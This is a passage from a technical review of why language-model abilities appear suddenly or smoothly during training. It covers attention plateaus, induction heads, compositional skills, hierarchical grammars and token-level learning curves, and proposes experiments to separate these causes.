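At the start of training, an attention head spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens. If the answer depends on only one of them, that token contributes very little to the prediction, so the model gets only a weak signal about how to use it. Zucchet and colleagues calculated how long this stage lasts in a task simple enough to solve by hand.

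Each example is a sequence of T random tokens, and each token is a list of d numbers. The correct answer is a fixed matrix multiplied by the last token, so the model has to learn both the matrix and where to look. Let w measure how far the model's matrix has moved towards the correct one, and let Δa be the extra attention score of the last token compared with the others. Both start at zero. Early in training, they follow

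dw/dt = (1 + Δa)/(T√d) and dΔa/dt = w/(T√d).

The solution is

w = sinh(t/(T√d)) and Δa = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1.

At first, w grows in proportion to t and Δa only in proportion to t². Training doesn't push attention toward the last token until the matrix is partly right, and the matrix improves slowly because the last token makes up only 1/T of its input. Later, the matrix and attention speed up each other's improvement, so both w and Δa grow exponentially and the loss falls steeply.

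The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the length of the sequence. Doubling T or quadrupling d therefore roughly doubles the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, the plateau is about B times shorter. Simulations of this simple model fit these predictions almost perfectly. Two-layer transformers also had a plateau and a sudden drop, but with different exponents (0.80 for T and 1.29 for d), so the formula is only a guide to the direction of each effect in real models.

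The same rule generates every example in this task, so the delay can't be due to the data containing too little information at first. Percolation explains the delay in the artificial language that way. The two explanations also differ on whether repetition helps. In the percolation model, repeating a pair doesn't help, because it adds no new link. Zucchet and colleagues found that if one value often fills the relevant position, the model learns to handle that value early, its attention moves to that position, and it then learns the other values sooner too.

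Both kinds of repetition helped in a more realistic task, in which the model reads pairs of tokens and has to recall the partner of one of them. Repeating the relevant pair within the sequence made this ability appear up to four times sooner, and showing certain tokens more often across examples made it appear up to twice as soon. Too much repetition backfired, because the models learned shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent answer, that fail when nothing repeats.

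### Induction heads

The usual solution to this recall task is an induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the model has read A followed by B and now reads A again, the head makes B more likely. It normally needs two layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer looks one token back, so that the list of numbers for B also records that A came before it.
2. A head in a later layer searches for a token whose predecessor matches the current token. It finds B and copies it into the prediction.

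Neither step helps much with this task without the other, which may be why they develop together. Zucchet and colleagues saw only one sudden drop in the loss, during which both attention patterns formed. The wait before the drop grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. The second exponent matters for the artificial language because adding properties also enlarges its vocabulary. Over the narrow range that Lubana and colleagues tested, a delay with an exponent of 0.79 would be hard to distinguish from one with the 0.5 that percolation theory predicts.

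In ordinary text, the timing of induction heads is surprisingly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on up to a billion tokens of English web text. To detect the heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the token that had followed it in the first. They found that the heads begin to form after about

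N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens, where B is now the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the timing varied little across three seeds.

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and 407 million for a batch of 512. The larger batch requires about nine times as much text but only about 780 updates instead of 2,800. Changing only the batch size can therefore move a jump a long way along a data-scaling curve.

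Aoyama and colleagues selected passages with more or fewer repeated word pairs and found that more repetition made the heads form faster once they had started, but did not significantly change when they started. This doesn't match the shorter plateaus that Zucchet and colleagues found. The experiments differed, since Zucchet and colleagues changed how often the relevant token appeared, while Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of passages with any repeated pair. The disagreement is still a reason not to apply the simple model too literally to English.

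### Giving an early model the later model's attention

If a missing attention pattern is holding a model back, supplying the pattern should produce the ability at once. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One test gave the model a string of numbers and then the same string without its last number, which the model had to predict.

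All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters passed this test by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned to pass it at very different training steps, and larger models learned earlier on average. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a plain-language account of the same study, one 410-million-parameter model gave the right answer a probability near zero for most of its training. The probability then rose to about 0.6 between two neighbouring checkpoints.

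For each run, the researchers took the last checkpoint that failed the test and the first that passed. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced only one head's attention weights with those from the later checkpoint. They repeated this for every head and chose the 16 that helped most, after excluding heads that had mainly shifted their weight to the first token. Replacing all 16 together recovered most of the improvement. The method also worked for continuing a numbered list and for working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

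This is strong evidence that the earlier model could already do everything except find the right tokens. But copying consists mostly of finding the right token, so the result may not hold for tasks that need more computation. The timing of the jump is also less precise than the plots suggest, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, apart. Each test used a single prompt, but the model became able to solve different prompts for the same task at different steps. The most helpful heads for two prompts overlapped only partly, though nearly five times as much as chance would predict.

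Testing with single prompts may also explain why copying appears at unpredictable times even though induction heads form at predictable ones. By the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should start to form near step 390 at Pythia's batch size. A model that solves the copying prompt tens of thousands of steps later probably had these heads long before but did not yet use them on that prompt.

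Baherwani and colleagues then trained new transformers on artificial tasks, where they knew which tokens mattered. In one task, the model reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in sudden drops, and one they examined closely came from two attention heads finding the inputs for one output bit. If each output depends on three inputs, there are 560 possible sets of inputs. If it depends on eight, there are 12,870, and the models made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct inputs, the models solved even this version in under 1,000 steps.

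Longer inputs made the plateau longer even when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each cell in a row takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. No model made progress on rows of 512 cells within 10,000 steps, but with the same help for attention, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps for rows of any length.

More attention heads also helped, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. On the task with bits, a model with 128 heads did well even though each head worked with a single number. But attention can't cause every abrupt change, since Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases of word prediction in models without a transformer's attention heads.

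### When a task needs several skills

To answer "What is 3 + 4 in French?", a model has to add and translate. If success at each step is independent of the other, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the two success rates, so a low rate on either step keeps that chance low.

In an early demonstration with images, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*) trained a diffusion model to draw objects of a requested shape, colour and size. They trained it on four of the eight combinations and tested it on the others, including a small blue triangle. The model learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but it kept drawing in red, the more common colour. It began to draw blue triangles of the right size only around the fortieth pass.

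The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If the probabilities are 0.9 each for shape and size and 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.16. When the probability for colour reaches 0.9, the product rises to 0.73, while the average of the three rises only from 0.67 to 0.90. The combined score therefore jumps when the model learns the last skill.

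Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for skills that arrive at random. If the model learns each of n skills with probability p at every step and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.001, this gives:

| Training steps | One skill | All five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 48% |
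| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 91% |

The curve for five skills starts to rise late and looks like a jump, particularly on a logarithmic axis. Measured in steps, though, it rises more gradually than the curve for one skill. The chance of having one skill takes about 2,200 steps to go from 10% to 90%, while the chance of having all five takes about 2,900. In this formula, requiring more skills mainly delays the rise, and the delay grows slowly. Going from five skills to ten delays the halfway point by only about 660 steps. The curve also describes an average over many runs. In a single run, the combined task becomes possible when the model acquires the last skill, so the task's jump is only as sudden as that skill's. Needing several skills at once explains why a task stays at zero while its parts improve, but an abrupt jump often needs a further explanation of why the last skill appeared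 suddenly.

Errors in multi-step problems can compound in the same way. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) tested models from 2024 on questions about Korean dates and zodiac signs, with solutions of five to seven steps. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that. Straight lines fitted to the smaller models' results predicted the larger models' scores on every step except the last. Son and colleagues suspect compounding errors, which is plausible because a chain of steps can make gradual progress look sudden, just as exact match does. They could test this more directly by multiplying the step scores and comparing the result with the final score.

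Real language models usually learn combined tasks after their parts. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested public checkpoints on simple tasks and on chains of them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming the "-ing" form and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task reached the chosen accuracy no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it came before at least one of them. This couldn't happen if the success rate on the combined task were strictly the product of the success rates on its parts, because that product is never larger than any one of them. All three cases in which the combined task came before both parts involved finding the first letter of a word, so the separate test for that skill may have been harder than using it within a chain.

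The models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Chance may therefore affect the timing of learning more than the order, though the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show small differences.

The assumption that skills develop independently fails more clearly in arithmetic. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units and carry upwards, but the models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the models also failed to learn the lower digits. The same thing happened when the digit was correct but didn't count towards the loss, so the noise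 wasn't the cause.

According to *Shattered Compositionality*, the model learns something about the carries from the higher digits, and without that information no single input digit helps predict the lower digits of the answer. Learning one thing therefore makes the next learnable, which is closer to Lubana and colleagues' claim about grammar than to a product of independent skills. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found another link of this kind in *Assign and Add*. Their small transformers learned modular addition first and then learned to look up the values of variables, and they used the same internal module for addition whether the numbers were given directly or through variables. A module shared by several tasks is a good candidate for what would make them improve together.

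### Separating the causes in the artificial language

Lubana and colleagues discuss composition and cooperating attention heads as other researchers' explanations, but their preprint also gives the heads behind in-context learning as an example of a structure that a model can acquire. If any useful change inside the network counts as a structure, then the learning of a structure can explain every jump and predicts nothing about when one will come. The more useful question is what determines the timing. Their artificial language is well suited to answering it, because researchers can change one thing at a time:

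| Change | If the proposed cause is right | If another cause sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Train 50 seeds and plot each run separately | Runs that learn a rule late also improve late on the tasks that need it | The two timings vary independently |
| Direct attention to the subject when the model predicts a descriptor | Descriptions still start to improve near step 10,000 if the model lacks word pairs | They improve much earlier if attention was the obstacle |
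| Use eight heads per layer instead of two, at the same total width | No change if the model lacks word pairs | An earlier rise if the heads are searching for a pattern |
| Increase the batch from 128 strings to 1,024 | The rise still comes after 1.28 million strings if only the data matters | It needs more strings if the number of updates matters |
| Teach the model to copy random strings first | Unscrambling still waits for the type constraints | Unscrambling improves as soon as the model knows the grammar |

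The proposed cause of the jump is that the model learns a shared rule once it has seen enough text. The experiment with 50 seeds would test this by using random differences in when each run learns the grammar. Researchers would need to compare individual runs, because averaging hides whether the run that learned the grammar last was also the last to unscramble sentences. The two delays could also occur together because a run is slow to learn everything, so researchers should also track an unrelated skill and check that its timing is less closely related to when the run learns the grammar.

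Directing the model's attention to the subject is the most informative test of why its descriptions take so long to improve. By step 1,000, chains of shared words in the training text already link most valid pairs. If the model's descriptions improved soon after that with this help, the obstacle was finding the subject. If they didn't, the model probably needed to see each descriptor more often. This test reverses the BERT experiment, which penalised attention between related words, and avoids the worry that a penalty might damage something else the model needs.

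The batch-size test takes little compute, and the two possibilities predict clearly different results. If the amount of data sets the timing, using eight times as many strings per step should move the rise from step 10,000 to about step 1,250. If descriptions behaved like induction heads in English, the number of updates needed would fall only by a factor of about 2.2. The rise would then come at roughly step 4,600, and the model would need 4.7 million strings instead of 1.28 million.

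For unscrambling, the simplest test is to remove the type constraints, so that any description can apply to any entity. The grammar, the vocabulary and the need to copy rare words would stay the same. If the late improvement on descriptive sentences still came at the same step, learning which descriptions suit which entities could not have caused it.

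## Can a model learn grammar without visible jumps?

A model can learn grammar even when its curve is smooth. Muckatira and colleagues' models, for example, learned several patterns of English while their loss fell smoothly. One explanation, from theories based on artificial grammars, is that the same kind of learning can produce either steps or a smooth curve, depending mainly on each rule's frequency and the distance between the words it connects.

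### Learning a grammar one level at a time

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies a language in which every sentence has the same tree. Each level of the tree has its own list of v hidden symbols. A hidden symbol turns into s symbols on the level below, following one of m equally likely rules, and two different symbols never produce the same group. With three levels and s = 2, one symbol at the top becomes two, then four, then eight tokens. The model reads the first seven tokens and predicts the eighth.

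The seventh token is a strong clue, because it comes from the same bottom-level symbol as the eighth. The fifth and sixth share only a higher symbol with it, and the first four share only the top one. Each level adds more random choices of rule, which weakens the correlation. If ℓ is the level of the lowest symbol that two tokens share, the typical size of their correlation is about

C = √((1 − f) / (v³m^(2ℓ−1))), with f = m/v^(s−1),

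where f is the share of all possible groups that the rules allow. In a sample of P sentences, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/(v√P). The real correlation stands out from this noise once the number of sentences reaches

P = v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f).

Each further level therefore takes m² times as many sentences. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the formulas give:

| Levels learned | Earlier tokens the model can use | Sentences needed | Possible last tokens, on average | Loss (upper bound) |
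|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

The correlations also reveal the hidden symbols, because pairs of tokens that come from the same symbol have the same correlations with the last token. A model can therefore treat these pairs as interchangeable and look for patterns one level up. This takes far less data than memorising sequences. With a fourth level, the language would have more than 10¹⁵ different 16-token sentences, but the formula puts the fourth step at about 89 million.

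Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on datasets of different sizes, and the loss fell in steps roughly where the formula predicted. When they gave the models only the last few tokens, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step. They also examined the internal activity of convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring tokens layer by layer. For each hidden symbol, they tested the effect of replacing it and of keeping it but picking another of its rules. Near the predicted dataset sizes, the activity stopped depending on which rule they had picked but still depended on the symbol. This is good evidence that the network had learned the hidden symbols and had not just become better at guessing.

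Like the percolation model, Cagnetta and Wyart's theory predicts when the data contain enough information, but they have not proved that training must use it at that point. Still, their thresholds are much closer to the observed steps than the percolation threshold, which came about 80 times too early, possibly because their networks trained on fixed datasets, so the amount of data limited them more than training time did.

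The steps follow a power law. In the example, each further level takes 64 times as much data as the one before and eventually cuts the remaining avoidable loss to about a quarter, which gives an exponent of one-third. With many levels, the curve could look like a straight line on log-log axes even though the model learned one level at a time.

### When the steps blur

The steps are sharp because all the rules are equally common and all the sentences have the same tree. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that real text has neither property. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) made some rules more common than others on one level of the tree, giving the k-th most common rule a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A rule that is half as common takes twice as much data to learn, so each step splits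 into m smaller ones.

If a = 1 and m = 8, the most common rule is 64 times as common as the rarest. The thresholds for one level then span a 64-fold range of data, the same factor that separates one level from the next. The model is still learning the rarest rules of one level when it starts on the next, so the flat stretches disappear. Some bumps should remain, because the most common rule accounts for about 65% of all uses. The long-run slope of the curve doesn't change, which experiments on transformers confirmed for several values of a.

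Unequal rule frequencies make more difference when the network has to name the symbol at the top of the tree. For the same tree depth and number of rules, its error falls in a single drop when the rules are equally common, but eventually declines as P^(−a/(1+a)) when they are not. For a = 1, the error then halves each time the data quadruples.

For real text, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the slope of the smooth curve in three steps:

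1. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). With P training tokens, the noise is about 1/√P, so correlations stand out up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
2. As a model uses more of the preceding tokens, the best loss it can achieve approaches a floor. The gap shrinks as n^(−γ).
3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, the gap shrinks as P^(−γ/(2β)).

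They measured β by counting tokens and γ from the losses of models trained at different context lengths. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes a fifth of the remaining gap. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. The usable distance grows gradually as text is added, and there are no fixed levels to produce steps.

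The losses of GPT-2-style models fell at about the predicted rates on both collections. Predicting the rates in advance is a stronger test than fitting a power law afterwards, though the WikiText prediction has a wide error (±0.025) and the usable distance reached only a few tens of tokens. The formula also doesn't include grammar. Its success supports the idea that more text lets a model use longer contexts, but a model could do that without building anything like the hidden symbols in the artificial language.

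The smooth average also hides separate bends. When Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss separately for each context length, the curves began to fall at different amounts of data. Once rescaled, the curves lined up as one.

### A smooth curve made of small jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces, called quanta, such as facts or skills. The model either has a given quantum or doesn't. If the k-th most useful quantum matters in a share of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and every quantum takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(α+1).

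For a simple illustration, let α = 1, so that the shares are about 0.61/k². Suppose that the model learns a skill after 100 relevant examples, and that its loss on those examples then drops from 1 to 0:

| Training examples | Skills learned | Total loss | Drop caused by the newest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.152 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.025 | 0.0011 |
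| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.0078 | 0.0001 |

Learning the first skill removes 61% of the loss at once, a drop that is easy to see. Learning the 77th is just as sudden on the examples that need it, but it lowers the total loss by only 0.0001.

Michaud and colleagues produced this pattern with an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops happened at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

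The results for language models were less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting those tokens takes several quanta. They also admit that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. They say a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

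They tried to find the quanta by grouping tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. The theory predicts that the group sizes should fall off with an exponent of 1.08, and they measured 1.24. They consider the difference within their measurement error, which is at least 0.2. The result is still weak support, because an exponent of 1.24 would imply that the loss falls with model size about three times as steeply, on a log-log plot, as it actually does. Liu and colleagues add that the groups often don't correspond to recognisable skills, and that the theory usually treats skills as independent. If grammar makes other skills easier to learn, as Lubana and colleagues claim, frequency alone can't determine the order in which a model learns skills.

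Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, following the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs. Their longest run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, again following a power law. When they aligned the curves at their midpoints, the average shape of the drop was similar for early and late tokens. They could reconstruct the slope of the total loss from this shared shape and the learning times alone. The same method worked in a sweep of 50 runs with different amounts of data.

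The fit doesn't prove that each token has a real jump, because an S-shaped curve can be gentle, and fitting one gives a midpoint even if the loss improves in several stages. The repeated runs are more persuasive. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different seeds, so random noise is unlikely to explain those drops.

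Giving more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn also made the validation loss fall 11% faster. A second version, which fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each text, achieved about the same gain. Predicting what a model will learn next is therefore useful, but the gain doesn't depend on the learning being sudden. A sudden drop in loss on one token could also come from learning a name or a fixed phrase, so even real jumps of this kind needn't involve grammar.

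Researchers have to group examples sensibly to connect hidden jumps with something the model has learned. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss by direction of movement in the model's parameters, then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English, some of these groups matched recognisable new abilities that the average loss had hidden.

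### Do models master the simpler parts first?

A grammar contains smaller grammars, called sub-grammars. In the language Lubana and colleagues built, for example, everything an object phrase can turn into forms a sub-grammar. Schulz and colleagues prove that a model's extra loss on a whole language, above the lowest possible loss, is the sum of its extra losses on the sub-grammars, each measured in the contexts where that sub-grammar occurs.

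Recursion multiplies these losses. Suppose a sentence can consist of two sentences joined by "and", and let R be the average number of sentences nested directly inside each sentence. If the model handles each part equally well wherever it occurs, the total extra loss is the extra loss from everything except the nested sentences, divided by 1 − R. If 10% of sentences split in two, R is 0.2 and the loss grows by a factor of 1.25. If 40% do, R is 0.8 and the factor is 5. The same improvement on a simple phrase therefore lowers the total loss much more in a highly recursive language.

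The sum could shrink one part at a time or in every part together. Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers, typically with two layers, on several hand-written grammars. The models improved on all the sub-grammars in parallel, whether these sat side by side or one inside another. The researchers say that children, by contrast, master simpler structures first.

Schulz and colleagues show that a model learns sub-grammars in parallel if a training update that improves it on one never makes it worse on another. They suspect that their models meet this condition because the grammars are so small. But the condition is weak, since a model could also meet it by improving on one sub-grammar while making no progress on another.

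These results seem to contradict the stepwise learning that Cagnetta and Wyart found. Schulz and colleagues point out that, unlike Cagnetta and Wyart, they use grammars that allow recursion and models that predict every token instead of only the last. Predicting every token averages over positions that need different amounts of context, which would blur the steps. Schulz and colleagues also plot training progress on the horizontal axis, while Cagnetta and Wyart plot dataset size. If a dataset is large enough to reveal every level from the start, the model doesn't need more data to learn any of them.

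A model can also have a low loss when it has only partly learned a rule. Schulz and colleagues trained a model on nested brackets and then tested it on unusually long strings. It predicted well when the strings were long but shallow, but its errors grew when the brackets were deeply nested. Deep nesting is rare in the training data, so these failures hardly affect the average loss.

Training on one sub-grammar first lowered the final loss of two-layer transformers, even though they spent less time on the full language, but it didn't lower the loss of four-layer ones. In both sizes, it made the attention layers of models trained from different random seeds more alike. The order of learning can therefore affect a network's internal structure, even when the network could learn everything in parallel.

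### Several internal mechanisms at once

Sudden changes inside a network may also leave little trace in its loss. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, looked for three mechanisms that researchers had found in large language models:

- induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern;
- function vectors, internal summaries of a task that researchers can copy from a prompt with examples into one without;
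- the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when researchers disable an earlier one.

One model with 17 million parameters was trained on documents generated by a grammar, with sections, paragraphs and sentences. Another of the same size was trained on sequences in which each token depended only on the few tokens before it.

In the model trained on the grammar, induction heads and function vectors both appeared at around step 6,000. The model had learned which tokens could come next by about step 4,000. Distances between words in its internal activity matched their distances in the grammatical tree only later in training. The other model developed none of the three mechanisms. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchical data are sufficient, but not necessary, to produce all three.

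However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. In the second model's data, looking further back than the last few tokens never helps, so an attention head that searches earlier text would be useless. Looking further back does help with the grammar's documents, because each has its own word order. A fairer control would be data with long-range repetition but no tree structure.

The evidence for the Hydra effect is also doubtful. Rohweder and colleagues measure how much the score of the correct token falls at one layer when they disable the layer before it, and they count a large fall as compensation. But a large fall seems to show that the later layer couldn't make up for the loss. The joint appearance of induction heads and function vectors is more convincing.

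It is unclear whether the loss jumped at the same time. The main text links two sharp drops in the loss to the two stages of learning the grammar. But according to the caption of the loss plot, the loss dropped twice for the model trained without a grammar and declined steadily for the model trained on the grammar. The appendix describes a flat stretch and a sharp decrease for that model.

### Which languages produce visible jumps?

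These theories and experiments point to several features of a language that affect the shape of the curve:

| Feature | Learning looks more sudden if | Learning looks more gradual if |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rules | They are about equally common | A few are very common and most are rare |
| Distance between related words | It takes a few fixed values, each tied to a level of the tree | It varies, and correlations fade steadily |
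| Data needed for successive levels | Each level takes many times more than the last | The levels take similar amounts |
| Share of tokens that a rule affects | Large | Small, so its effect disappears in the average |

The first feature may help explain the early jump in the artificial language that Lubana and colleagues built. Its 200 verbs are equally common, and each has appeared about 430 times in training by step 1,000. Chance makes these counts vary by only about 5%, so if the model needs a certain number of occurrences to learn a verb, it will learn nearly all of them together. If the verbs instead followed a typical word-frequency pattern, with the k-th most common verb appearing in proportion to 1/k, the most common would reach 430 occurrences at about step 30 and the rarest at about step 5,900.

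Training a model on that version would test whether equal frequencies caused the jump in the relative type constraints. If the score climbed gradually, they probably did. If it still jumped, the model probably learned something that all the verbs share, such as where to find the subject. Equal frequencies can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptors in this language are also about equally common, yet the model's score on them climbs slowly.
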